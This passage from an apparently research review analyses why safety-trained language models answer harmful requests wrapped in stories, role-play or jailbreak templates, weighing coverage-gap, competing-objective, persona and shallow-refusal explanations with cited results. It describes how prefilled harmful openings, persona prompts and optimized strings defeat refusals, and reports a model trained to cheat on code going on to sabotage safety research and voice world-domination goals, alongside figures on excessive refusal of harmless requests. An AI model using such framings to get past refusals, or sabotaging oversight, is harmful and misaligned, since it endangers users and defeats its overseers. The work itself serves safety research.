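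| Qwen2.5 3B | Refusals | 2.2% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Safe character | 2.0% | 41.6% |

Before safety training, the templates made almost no difference. Afterward, the models rarely gave harmful answers to plain questions but still gave them to many questions in templates. Training on refusals made the models safer in both conditions, but more so on plain questions, which created the difference.

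The coverage-gap explanation predicts this, but so does the competing-objectives explanation, because a model with no safety training has no safety objective for a template to compete with.

The safe character helps refine the coverage account. On two of the three models, training with it led to fewer harmful answers in templates than training with ordinary refusals, although both training sets contained the same harmful questions. On a separate set of 520 harmful requests, Gemma's rate of harmful answers was 2.3% with the safe character and 16.7% with ordinary refusals. A measure of coverage that only counted harmful examples would not capture this difference. The advantage did not extend to models already trained as assistants. On Qwen3 4B, Pang and colleagues found an average rate of 3.5% with the safe character and 0.9% with ordinary refusals.

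Variety seems to matter more than quantity. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trained models to draft an answer, check it for safety, and only then reply. Training on 500 examples sampled from a collection of 80,000 gave strong protection, while including more types of jailbreak improved resistance to types left out of training. That fits the strong reading, which predicts that examples help most where there were no similar ones before. The training method also mattered. With 63,000 examples from a single source, the draft-and-check method did better against several attacks than ordinary training on 262,000 examples from a similar source.

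The most direct fix is to train a model to give the same response with and without a frame. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) collected harmful requests that a model refused when they were put plainly but answered when they were put in a frame, such as a role-play. They then trained the model to answer the framed version with the refusal it had given to the plain one. On one benchmark, this reduced successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. The tests included frames that were not in the training data, so the improvement did not depend entirely on familiar ones. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses a similar design, training on 100 harmful requests and testing on 100 others in the same format, so it tests whether the training generalizes to new requests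 but not to new kinds of frame.

Irpan and colleagues also tried training the hidden states themselves, so that a wrapped prompt produced states close to those of the plain one. If distance from plain requests causes the failure, reducing that distance should be an effective fix. But 38.1% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash still succeeded, averaged over two benchmarks, compared with 5.7% when the researchers trained its answers. In a related experiment on *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, training the answers reduced the problem while moving the hidden states further apart. A model can evidently learn to give similar responses to prompts even when their hidden states differ. This counts against using overall distance between hidden states as the measure of coverage, although distance along particular directions might do better.

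After the more effective training, Gemini answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 88.3% after the hidden-state training. In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) argue that models trained to resist attacks often learn surface features of the attacks instead of what makes them dangerous. They report that adding a single word associated with attacks raised false refusals by up to 50% in such models. They also argue that extra examples cannot teach a distinction when the input lacks the relevant information, as when an agent cannot tell whether a user authorized it to delete a file. R is an easier case, because Li and Zhao accept that a model can learn to recognize harm in the text itself.

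### Experiments that change the weight on helpfulness

If objectives compete in training, changing their relative weight should change the result. Several teams have varied this weight. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) tried five weights between 0.2 and 0.8 on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models and plotted the resulting trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) compared training on each reward alone with training on both. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) kept the model's overall drift from its starting point fixed as the weight varied. Without that control, a new weight might also change how much the model learns.

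These experiments support the claim that training involves a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, but its size depends partly on how the training method combines the two. The method in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* scored slightly lower on harmlessness than methods that focus on maximizing it, but much higher on helpfulness.

The conflict between helpfulness and safety seems to have nearly disappeared in *AlphaAlign* (2025). The paper removed the helpfulness reward to see what it contributed, and concluded that the reward preserved the model's general abilities without making it less safe. Two objectives conflict only when they favor different answers to the same prompt. That was probably rare here because the helpfulness reward distinguished good from mediocre answers to harmless requests, so it gave the model no incentive to answer harmful ones.

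Researchers would need to report refusals of plain and framed requests separately at each weight to find out whether the balance explains framing vulnerability. In the invented example, doubling the weight on harm restores refusal when a story adds to the pull toward complying, but has no effect when a story hides the harm. If extra weight on safety didn't change how often the model refused requests framed as stories, a recognition gap would be the better explanation. The test is imperfect, because training with more weight on safety may also teach the model to notice more harm.

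Another option is to change the form of safety training. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes two models with the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training. One learned to refuse unsafe requests, and the other learned to give the most helpful answer that was still safe. The same design could test competing objectives in stories, since the second kind of training reduces the conflict by giving the model a safe way to respond.

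### The five questions applied to both accounts

The weak readings only restate the effect, so they fail the first question. The table applies all five questions to the strong readings and splits competing objectives into two claims, one about the training reward and one about the running model.

| Question | Coverage gap | Conflict in the reward | Conflict in the running model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
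| Adds to the effect? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable without the outcome? | Yes, with a distance fixed beforehand | Yes, developers set the terms | Only with separate measures of pull and harm |
| Names parts and activities? | Training examples, but not what they changed | Reward terms, but not what they changed | Yes |
| Predicts untried interventions? | How far new examples carry over | What a new weight would do | What changing either quantity would do |
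| Parts really there? | Yes, if the training data are known | Yes, in models trained this way | Found in small reward models |

Developers can check for a coverage gap or a conflict in the reward by inspecting their own data and rewards. Outsiders usually can't, so Wei and colleagues had to infer both from behavior. Neither explanation identifies what training changed inside the network. A conflict in the running model would supply that step, but this claim has the least direct evidence, since a reward model's neurons cannot show how an assistant decides whether to answer R.

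## What persona attribution claims

Persona attribution proposes that safety training changed the network's representation of who is speaking. In the *persona selection model*, which Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026, a base model learns many characters, or *personas*, because it has to predict what each would say next. It can already serve as a crude assistant if someone gives it a document laid out as a conversation and lets it write the assistant's side. Post-training makes that assistant more knowledgeable and helpful, but it remains a character from roughly the range learned in pretraining.

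If persona attribution is right, training should teach a model more than the behavior it rewards, because behavior is also evidence of what a character is like. Anthropic found that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. This wider misconduct did not appear when the training prompts explicitly asked for cheating. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to a child who learns to bully and a child who learns to play a bully in a school play.

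Bayes's rule, which governs how evidence should change a probability, makes the argument more exact. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if true ÷ probability of the evidence if false)

Suppose the Assistant has a 1% chance of being malicious. A malicious Assistant would cheat unasked half the time, and an ordinary one 5% of the time. Training on one example of unasked cheating then multiplies the odds of malice by 10, which raises the probability to about 9%. If the prompt asks for cheating, and either character would comply 90% of the time, training on the same code doesn't change the odds.

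Marks and colleagues raise two doubts about their own account. Post-training may also give a network goals that belong to no persona, and the account may fit less well as post-training gets longer. One popular version of the first doubt is that a single underlying agent, with goals of its own, plays every persona. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for preferences shared by all their personas, which might belong to such an agent. They found no clear sign of any, though they tested only seven personas.

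### Inferring the speaker from a frame

We can apply the same rule to a prompt. Suppose that without a frame, the probability that the speaker is a character who would answer R is 0.02. Suppose also that each frame is five times as likely to appear in text where such a character is speaking as in text where the Assistant is. The odds that such a character is speaking start at 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.02, and each frame multiplies them by 5.

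| Frames around R | Odds | Probability of a character who would answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| One | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Two | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Three | 2.55 | 0.72 |

This reproduces the pattern assumed for R, in which a story within a story does worse than a story. It also shows how frames that are equally strong as evidence can have very unequal effects. The first adds about 7 percentage points and the third adds 38.

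But the result depends on the factor of 5, and the second frame need not have the same factor as the first. Once the prompt has established a fiction, another layer of fiction may reveal little more about the speaker. With factors of 5, 2 and 1.2, the probabilities would be about 0.09, 0.17 and 0.20. A factor below 1 would make refusal more likely, which could fit Kanke's finding that models refused more when users announced an intent to manipulate.

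The factors therefore have to come from data other than the refusal rates. One option is to ask the model harmless questions inside each frame about the speaker's name, work or opinions, and count how often it answers as someone other than the Assistant. Researchers could then use those counts to predict refusal.

Even with measured factors, the calculation would only describe what a good reader should conclude about the speaker, which makes it an account at Marr's computational level. The network might keep an estimate of the speaker in its hidden states and use it to choose each word. Or it might have learned many separate associations between kinds of prompt and kinds of continuation that happen to give similar results. Researchers could find and change a variable for the speaker only in the first case.

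The probability of 0.72 is ambiguous too. It could mean that 72 answers in 100 come from the other character and the rest from the Assistant, or that every answer is a blend of the two.

### Whether the Assistant is replaced or retained

"The model takes a different character to be speaking" can mean two things, which can't both be true of the same answer. The frame may *replace* the Assistant, so that the network generates text as another character and the Assistant's values no longer apply. Or the frame may *retain* the Assistant as the author, who writes the other character's lines as a novelist writes dialogue for a murderer.

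A novelist can write convincing dialogue for a murderer and still decide that the book doesn't need working instructions. In the same way, if the Assistant is retained, answering R is a failure of the Assistant's judgment about what belongs in a story. This is close to an action gap, because the model detects the harm and answers anyway. If the Assistant is replaced, its judgment plays no part in the answer.

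Prompted role-play seems to leave a model's representation of the facts mostly unchanged, which favors retention. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five general types from the past. They tested false claims that each character would have believed, such as Darwin's likely belief that light travels through an ether. They read the model's states with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones.

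With a persona prompt, the model identified itself as the character every time, but its representation of truth hardly changed. Further training on 300 answers in character had little more effect, moving the false beliefs only 0.05 of the way from the probe's average for false statements to its average for true ones. When challenged, the trained models defended 14.2% of these beliefs and often backed down while staying in character.

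A different kind of training had a deeper effect. It produces *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior misbehaves much more widely. Sturgeon and colleagues found that this training moved false statements about historical evils by 0.28 on the same scale, and that the model defended 56% of the false claims they tested. So a result about characters that a prompt brings out may not hold for characters that training produces.

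Some representations of fact do change with the role the model plays. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a role-play in which two language models argue about whether they are conscious. The model's representation of which statements were factual flipped each time it switched sides. The paper attributes this to role-play rather than to a change in what the model knows. The topic may also matter, since the existence of the ether is a settled question and whether language models are conscious is not.

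Preferences are more relevant to R than facts are, and the evidence on preferences favors replacement. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe to predict which of two tasks Gemma 3 27B would choose. They then gave the model finished answers, some harmful and some benign, and recorded the probe's scores. Harmful answers scored 4.52 points below benign ones when the model was acting as the Assistant, but 1.15 points above them under a prompt for an evil persona. With a comparison probe, which used a separate model's representation of the same text, the gap shrank but did not reverse, so the wording of the conversation probably doesn't explain the reversal.

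An author who disapproved of a villain would presumably keep rating harmful answers as worse, but would also have to keep track of what the villain would like. The probe may have picked up the villain's preferences instead of the author's. Gilg and colleagues consider a similar possibility, that the probe tracks obedience to the persona prompt. They argue against it by reporting that adding the probe's direction to the hidden states could make the model choose tasks that went against the prompt.

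The answer may depend on the kind of frame. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 4B with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks hidden states into features that people can often interpret. They compared the model answering normally, playing one of four personas (including an English teacher and a dog), and writing a story. Some features produced habits typical of the Assistant, such as comforting the user or offering help. On average, these features were active in 81.8% of normal samples and 56.6% of role-play samples, but each was active in no more than 2.2% of story samples.

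Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role-play persona keeps a core of the Assistant and that a story character lacks it. Under R, a story would then be closer to replacement than a role-play is. But the evidence about stories is weaker than it appears from the numbers. An Assistant writing a story would have no reason to comfort the user mid-story, so the absence of habits like this doesn't show that the Assistant is gone. The conversations were also about emotions, and none of them tested whether the model would refuse a harmful request.

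Another of their results suggests that replacement and retention are matters of degree. Two features were active in fewer than 8% of normal samples but in most role-plays and all requested stories. When Danilov and colleagues pushed the hidden states away from these features, the output often read like the Assistant trying to portray a character, sometimes with an introduction in the Assistant's own voice. Pushing the hidden states toward them made the characters more vivid.

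Choices within longer fiction look more like retention. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) turned books and scripts into simulated worlds and compared what each character did with what the same model did without the persona. In three out of four choices, the model's default was already acceptable for the persona. Where they differed, the model was more cautious. If this caution carries over to harmful requests, a model playing a villain should refuse R more often than the villain would.

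### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a representation of the speaker in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and generated 1,200 answers per role by combining five role prompts with 240 questions. From the answers in which the model had taken on the role, and from its default answers, they computed a direction:

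Assistant Axis = average default state − average state across roles

Evaluators and consultants were near the Assistant's end of this direction, while ghosts and bards were far from it. When Lu and colleagues pushed two base models toward the Assistant's end, the models more often described helpful professionals, such as therapists. This supports the claim that post-training builds on a character type already present after pretraining.

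To test whether a model's position on the axis predicts harmful answers, the researchers gave the model a role and an unrelated question, then recorded its position before asking a harmful question. The measurement therefore did not depend on whether the model complied. Position correlated with the rate of harmful answers at between 0.39 and 0.52, accounting for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. But models playing demons gave more harmful answers than models playing angels, although both roles were about equally far from the Assistant. Distance alone is therefore not enough to predict compliance, because the character the model adopts also matters.

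A role prompt could move the model along the axis and separately make it more compliant, so Lu and colleagues intervened on the hidden states directly. They used prompts that assigned the model a persona likely to comply. These prompts produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the harmful questions alone. Pushing the hidden states toward the Assistant reduced the rate significantly. The models usually still engaged with the question, but harmlessly, so the intervention did more than trigger refusals.

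They also tried a gentler intervention, *activation capping*, which changes a hidden state only when it falls too far from the Assistant's end:

new state = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the hidden state, v is the axis scaled to length 1, h·v is the state's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the state is at 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the state is at 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds three units of v and moves the state to 5. In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. Anthropic's summary of the study puts the reduction at roughly 50%.

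Position on the axis therefore causally affects compliance. It is less clear whether the axis represents the speaker. The axis averages all the differences between the Assistant's answers and role-played ones, which could include caution and tone as well as identity, and capping affects all of these at once.

In one conversation, Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. With capping, Qwen still played the broker, but it refused harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives. If the axis represented only who was speaking, capping should have made Qwen speak as the Assistant again, not as the broker. This is a single example, but it fits retention better, where the axis reflects how far the Assistant's standards govern what a character does.

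A better experiment would separate identity from caution. Researchers could look for one direction that changes the speaker's name and life story in harmless conversations, and another that changes how carefully the same speaker answers. If changing only the identity restored refusal of R, that would greatly strengthen the case that a persona representation causes compliance. Lu and colleagues add that they tested no frontier or reasoning models, and that a single direction probably misses some of what makes up the Assistant.

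### The charge that any answer fits some character

The weak reading of persona attribution can fairly be criticized for ruling nothing out. Whatever the model outputs, we can describe a character who would have produced it. If the model answers R, we can say the speaker was a reckless narrator, and if it refuses, a careful one.

Persona attribution holds that a character has many traits, so evidence of one trait should predict others that training never touched. Claude's training on cheating contained no lessons about world domination. In a similar case from emergent misalignment, Sturgeon and colleagues used models trained on bad medical advice and found that the false statements that moved furthest toward "true" were ones that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible. A malicious character would connect bad medical advice with these statements, which otherwise have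 little in common with it.

These explanations came after the original discoveries, and the opposite result might have been just as easy to explain. If Claude had learned to cheat but remained otherwise harmless, someone could have said that most people who cut corners in their code are lazy, not malicious. The Bayesian version is harder to adjust to fit either result. As long as malicious characters cheat more often than ordinary ones, unasked cheating has to make malice more likely, even if laziness remains the better guess. Finding no increase in malice would count against the account, but the account does not predict how large the increase should be.

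*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) trained models to show a trait, such as sycophancy, in some domains and measured how often they showed it in others. The rates inside and outside the training domains often fell along a straight line when plotted on a probit scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. Researchers can therefore predict how far a trait will spread and test the prediction. However, the paper defines a persona as a consistent pattern of behavior, and such patterns could spread in this regular way even if the network had no representation of a speaker.

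Pang and colleagues' experiment with a safe character also counts as a test of persona attribution in situations the models were not trained on. Persona attribution predicts that the safe character will do better than ordinary refusals inside jailbreak templates, and it did in two of the three models.

The finding about requested cheating may need qualification as well. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context. If asking for the cheating had that effect, a model could pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled its training. The model would then still have learned the malicious character, and the request would only have changed when that character appears.

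The strong readings rule out some results about framing vulnerability. If a story makes the model comply by replacing the Assistant, the speaker's harmless traits should change too. A story that removed the Assistant's refusals but left its name, opinions and manner intact would count against replacement. So would a story that made an angel as willing to answer R as a demon, unless the model's angels also showed unusual values on harmless questions.

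### The five questions applied to persona attribution

As with the other accounts, the weak reading fails the first question. The strong readings do better, but they require different findings.

| Question | Assistant replaced | Assistant retained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adds to the effect? | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable without the outcome? | Yes, from harmless questions and hidden states | Only with signs of an author behind the character |
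| Names parts and activities? | A representation of the speaker that guides the answer | The same, plus the Assistant's judgment of what fiction may contain |
| Predicts untried interventions? | Restoring the Assistant as speaker restores refusal | Changing that judgment restores refusal while the character still speaks |
| Parts really there? | An axis that affects compliance but may not represent the speaker | Assistant features active in role-play, with little trace in stories |

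The two readings also call for different fixes. If a story replaces the Assistant, a developer should make the Assistant harder to displace. If the Assistant remains as the author, it might still write the answer to R into a character's lines even after that fix, so the developer would need to train the Assistant's judgment about what a story can include.

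## What shallow refusal claims

The other three accounts are meant to explain why a model becomes willing to answer R in a story. Shallow refusal is a narrower claim about where safety training has its effect within an answer. It began with a measurement Qi and colleagues made in 2024 on Llama 2 and Gemma models.

### The pattern Qi and colleagues measured

The researchers compared a safety-trained model with its base model one token at a time, using the same texts for both. To get these texts, they had a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working safeguards write a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful requests. At every position in an answer, they gave both models the request and the answer so far, and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the next token.

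*KL divergence* measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are. If P is the safety-trained model's and Q is the base model's, then

KL = sum over all tokens v of P(v) × log(P(v) / Q(v))

The KL divergence is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities, and it grows when P gives high probability to tokens that Q gives low probability. Suppose the next token can only be a word of refusal or a word of compliance. If the safety-trained model gives refusal a probability of 0.95 and the base model gives it 0.05, the KL divergence is about 2.65. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, it is about 0.02.

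In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence was about 1.8 early in the answer and still about 0.5 later.

Two experiments by Qi and colleagues suggest that the opening of an answer matters a great deal. In the first, they started base models' answers with a short refusal. Harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama 2, depending on the wording, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. A base model can evidently continue a refusal it is given. In the second, they gave the safety-trained Llama 2 the opening of a harmful answer. The model, which otherwise almost never answered harmfully, did so 42.1% of the time after five tokens and 57.0% after 40.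 Over 40% of its answers did not count as harmful even after 40 tokens, so safety training still had some effect.

The KL pattern precisely describes how safety training changed a model's outputs. In Craver's terms it is a phenomenal model, like the 1952 equations for the nerve cell. It doesn't identify anything inside the network, and it counts every difference between the base model and the safety-trained one, including those unrelated to safety. When Bach and colleagues listed the tokens that the base model favored more than the safety-trained one, most were punctuation, formatting and common words. They also point out that the pattern shows what happens in safety training but not why.

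### Why training might leave later tokens alone

Qi and colleagues suggested that the training data lack examples of a model starting a harmful answer and then refusing. People who write sample refusals don't begin with half a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it no longer produces harmful openings for training to penalize. Shallow refusal is therefore partly a coverage gap, in which the training data miss positions within the answer rather than genres.

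*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, June 2026) gives a more mathematical explanation. It starts from the tendency of language models to continue a text the way it began. Once a refusal is under way, the base model can already predict the rest, so the later tokens provide little training signal.

Training adjusts a model's weights according to a *gradient*, which gives the size and direction of the change that each example calls for. Lyu and colleagues assume that after some position in the answer, the base model gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small. They prove that at those positions

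size of the gradient of the next-token probabilities < C × √(2ε)

Here C is a limit on how strongly the model's raw token scores respond to a change in its weights. The table gives the limit for three values of ε.

| ε | Next token's probability is above | Limit on the gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.2C |
| 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.5C |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | C |

The limit is strict when the next token's probability is 0.98, but at 0.5 it restricts nothing, because the gradient can't exceed 0.5C however a model spreads its probabilities. The extreme case is two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each. The theorem therefore adds information only when the next token's probability is above 0.875.

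Lyu and colleagues measured these probabilities in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using refusals and harmful answers to 256 requests. The probabilities rose sharply after the opening and then leveled off, but the values the researchers discuss are around 0.5, far below what the theorem needs. They call the result a "soft empirical analogue" of their assumption and say it does not literally verify it. They argue that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many words would fit equally well.

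That is true, but it doesn't make the bound hold. Ordinary fine-tuning on a written refusal pushes up each token's score by 1 minus the probability the token already has. A token with a probability of 0.05 gets a push of 0.95, and one with a probability of 0.5 gets a push of 0.5. If a refusal has five opening tokens at 0.05 and 100 later ones at 0.5, the pushes total 4.75 for the opening and 50 for the rest, though pushes from different tokens can partly cancel. The measurements support the weaker claim that each later token adds less training signal than each opening token, but they don't show that the opening gets most of the signal.

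The proof extends to many training steps, but the more steps there are, the smaller each must be, which limits how far the weights can move in total. The theorem thus covers a modest amount of training on an idealized kind of text.

A more favorable reading of the same numbers is that a model may be unsure which word comes next in a refusal yet almost certain that the refusal will continue. Training on the later tokens would then mostly teach phrasing. The theorem can't capture this distinction because it counts exact tokens, but an argument in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) can. The paper considers training that penalizes a whole answer for being harmful, and proves that the gradient at each position depends on how much the choice of token there changes the expected harm.

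Suppose half of a model's answers open with a refusal and have an expected harm of 0.02, while the other half open some other way and have an expected harm of 0.90. The average is 0.46, so the opening moves the expected harm up or down by 0.44. Ten words into a refusal, the choice between two polite phrases might move it by 0.01. Young's limit on the gradient is proportional to the typical size of this movement, so it is 44 times as high at the opening. Once no later word can change the harm, the gradient from this penalty is zero, even if the exact words are still hard to predict.

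Young concludes that standard training objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well developers optimize them. That follows only if the opening of a response determines whether it is harmful. A story can open with the same line of narration whether or not it later answers R, so the opening doesn't determine whether the story is harmful. By Young's reasoning, training on framed requests should then put more of its signal later in the response, as long as the model still sometimes answers those requests harmfully.

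Bach and colleagues offer another explanation. They argue that gradients weaken along the answer because an early token influences every later prediction, while a late token contributes only to its own. If position were the main cause, however, it should be hard to train the model's predictions at later tokens. Qi and colleagues used only 256 harmful requests to train Llama 2 to refuse after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and the KL divergence at later tokens became much higher.

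Depth also varies between training methods. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged curriculum with standard preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and measured how strongly each method suppressed the tokens of 200 harmful answers. Over positions 20 to 100, average suppression was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with the curriculum. The paper calls this depth a mechanistic explanation of why the curriculum protects against attacks on the opening. By the standards used here, it is still a pattern in the outputs, but a useful one, because it shows that a given model shouldn't be assumed shallow without measuring it.

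### Three things "shallow" can mean

Qi and colleagues use "shallow" to mean that refusal acts early in the output, and they note that safety could have other kinds of depth. Researchers also call refusal shallow when only a few components of the network carry it, or when it responds to surface features of a request, such as particular words, instead of its meaning. Refusal can be shallow in one of these ways without being shallow in the others. For example, a model could decide whether to refuse before writing its first token, but base that decision on a good understanding of what the user wants and use components throughout the network to make it.

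Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, studied how many components carry refusal. They trained three base models to refuse in three ways: by imitating refusals, by imitating refusals that come with reasoning, and by learning preferences between safe and unsafe answers. They then swapped internal states between runs on harmful and harmless prompts to find which components affected refusal. In the results for Gemma 2 9B, the spread of components predicts safety poorly. The attack column covers 420 prompts, some of them plain requests and others using techniques such as role-play.

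| Training | Components that affect refusal | Harmful answers under attack | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | Spread evenly | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Imitation with reasoning | Uneven, a few dominate | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Preferences | Spread evenly | 0.0% | 31.6% |

Training by imitation and training on preferences each produced a model with refusal spread evenly across its components, yet one of these models was the most vulnerable of the three and the other gave no harmful answers. The third model, which had a few dominant components, fell between them in vulnerability and rarely refused harmless requests.

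Nguyen and colleagues also found that the Llama and Gemma models trained by imitation were especially weak against role-play and similar attacks. They attribute this to refusal being concentrated in attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Earlier studies had found these heads to be sensitive to particular words. This explanation fits Llama better than Gemma, because they also report that Gemma's refusal was spread evenly over its components. They did not test whether rewording a request without changing its meaning would change what those heads do. Li and Zhao's finding that one suspicious word can greatly increase false refusals is more direct evidence that some refusals depend on surface features.

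Even "early in the output" can mean either that a token is chosen early or that it stands near the start of the text. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so the two coincide. A *diffusion language model* starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, in any order. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, used such models to separate the two. Before the first step, they placed a short refusal at different points in a 128-token answer and let two base models fill in the rest. The table shows how often the result was unsafe.

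| Position of the refusal | LLaDA base model | Dream base model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 86.3% | 66.5% |
| At the start | 7.7% | 10.9% |
| A quarter of the way in | 35.1% | 35.8% |
| Three quarters of the way in | 41.9% | 60.4% |

The refusal was in place before the model chose anything, so its timing was the same in every case. It helped most when placed at the start. In LLaDA, it more than halved unsafe answers even when placed near the end, so being chosen early matters apart from being read early. In Dream, a refusal near the end made little difference. For left-to-right models, the KL pattern cannot separate the effect of being chosen early from that of being read early.

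### The case for a broad explanation

Qi and colleagues state in their published abstract that shallow alignment "universally contributes" to several known weaknesses. They support this with an experiment, which is stronger evidence than giving the weaknesses a shared label. If several attacks succeed because safety training barely affects later tokens, deepening its effect should help against all of them, and it did. After the recovery training, harmful answers fell from 42.1% to 2.8% for requests with a five-token harmful opening, from 54.9% to 11.3% when an attacker varied how the system picks tokens, and from 36.5% to 18.4% when an attacker added a string of text optimized to defeat refusal. The model's general usefulness hardly changed.

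Further training on harmful examples usually destroys refusal, and it changes the model's predictions for the first few tokens most. When Qi and colleagues limited those changes for the first five tokens, Llama 2 gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time instead of 88.9%. Because this experiment intervenes on the supposed cause, it is much stronger evidence than the KL pattern alone.

The account has limits even for these attacks, since about half of the optimized strings that had worked still worked. Prateek Mittal, one of Qi's co-authors, says in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper alignment is necessary for stronger defenses but not enough by itself. Lyu and colleagues found that harmful answers can also begin partway through a response, after the model has started to refuse, so they trained a model to return to refusal from any point. On 200 requests,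 this training reduced the success rate of one attack, in which another language model writes the prompts, from 7.5% to 1.0%.

*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) extended the account to long conversations and turned it into a defense. The model writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, then its reply. Training rewarded the model for making the right decision in the last turn. On five sets of multi-turn attacks, the average rate of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3 8B. But refusals of harmless requests also increased, on one test from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama.

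When Ma and colleagues removed the decision but kept the assessment, safety fell on every set of attacks. They also report that forcing the model to write a decision to refuse produced a safe reply every time, even before training. A short early passage can therefore control the rest of an answer. The KL divergence between the trained and untrained versions was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision, and faded afterward. The effect of training had moved to the place where the model decided what to do, as we would expect from Young's argument but not from an explanation based only on position.

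### Why refusal fails to begin

None of this explains why framing R as a story can get a model to begin without refusing. To answer R, the model has to do this and then continue to the harmful part. Let *a* be the probability of the first step, and *b* the probability of the second given the first. The probability of a harmful answer is *a* × *b*. The table uses invented values.

| Request | *a* | *b* | Harmful answers |
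| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain R | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.9% |
| R in a story | 0.6 | 0.9 | 54% |
| Plain R, after recovery training | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05% |
| R in a story, after recovery training | 0.6 | 0.05 | 3% |

Shallow refusal explains why *b* is high. But *b* is just as high for the plain request, so the difference between 0.9% and 54% comes entirely from *a*. A high *b* is a background condition, like the oxygen in Lipton's example of the fire.

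The last two rows show why recovery training could still be a good repair. It reduces the gap between the story and the plain request from about 53 percentage points to about 3 without changing *a*. A developer who saw this improvement might conclude that shallow refusal explains framing vulnerability, even though the story still gets past the opening just as often.

A model may have the information it needs to stop a harmful answer and not use it, so lack of recognition may not be what keeps *b* high. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally introduce the assistant's turn into the middle of answers and read the model's hidden states at those markers. These states distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, and did so more clearly the further the answer had gone. Hidden states at the answer's ordinary words were much less informative.

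Ma and colleagues come closest to explaining *a*. They propose that an attacker steers a conversation until a compliant opening is the natural way to continue. By the same reasoning, narration is the natural way to open a story. But a compliant opening is often the natural way to continue from a plain request too. The base models that Qi and colleagues tested answered most plain harmful requests, and safety training almost completely overcame that tendency. A story must therefore weaken the effect of safety training at the first few tokens, and another account has to explain how. According to shallow refusal, those tokens are where the effect is strongest.

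Wang and colleagues found that refusals can start to form in diffusion models and then fade. Refusal words appeared during the generation of 96% to 98% of unsafe answers but remained in only 2% to 4%. In safe answers, they remained at least 98% of the time, and the signals lasted roughly three to four times as long. If left-to-right models behave similarly, a story may leave the tendency to refuse in place and give the model a stronger tendency to narrate, which would fit the competing-objectives explanation. But the evidence is thin, because signs of refusal that appear in nearly every answer may mean little by themselves, and the prompts were harmful requests and attacks designed for diffusion models, not stories.

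Researchers could investigate this in ordinary models by measuring the KL divergence between a safety-trained model and its base model at the first token of an answer to R, with R asked plainly and then within a story. If the divergence nearly vanished in the story, safety training would have little effect on how that answer begins, as a coverage gap predicts. If it stayed high but the model still narrated instead of refusing, some other influence would be outweighing the training.

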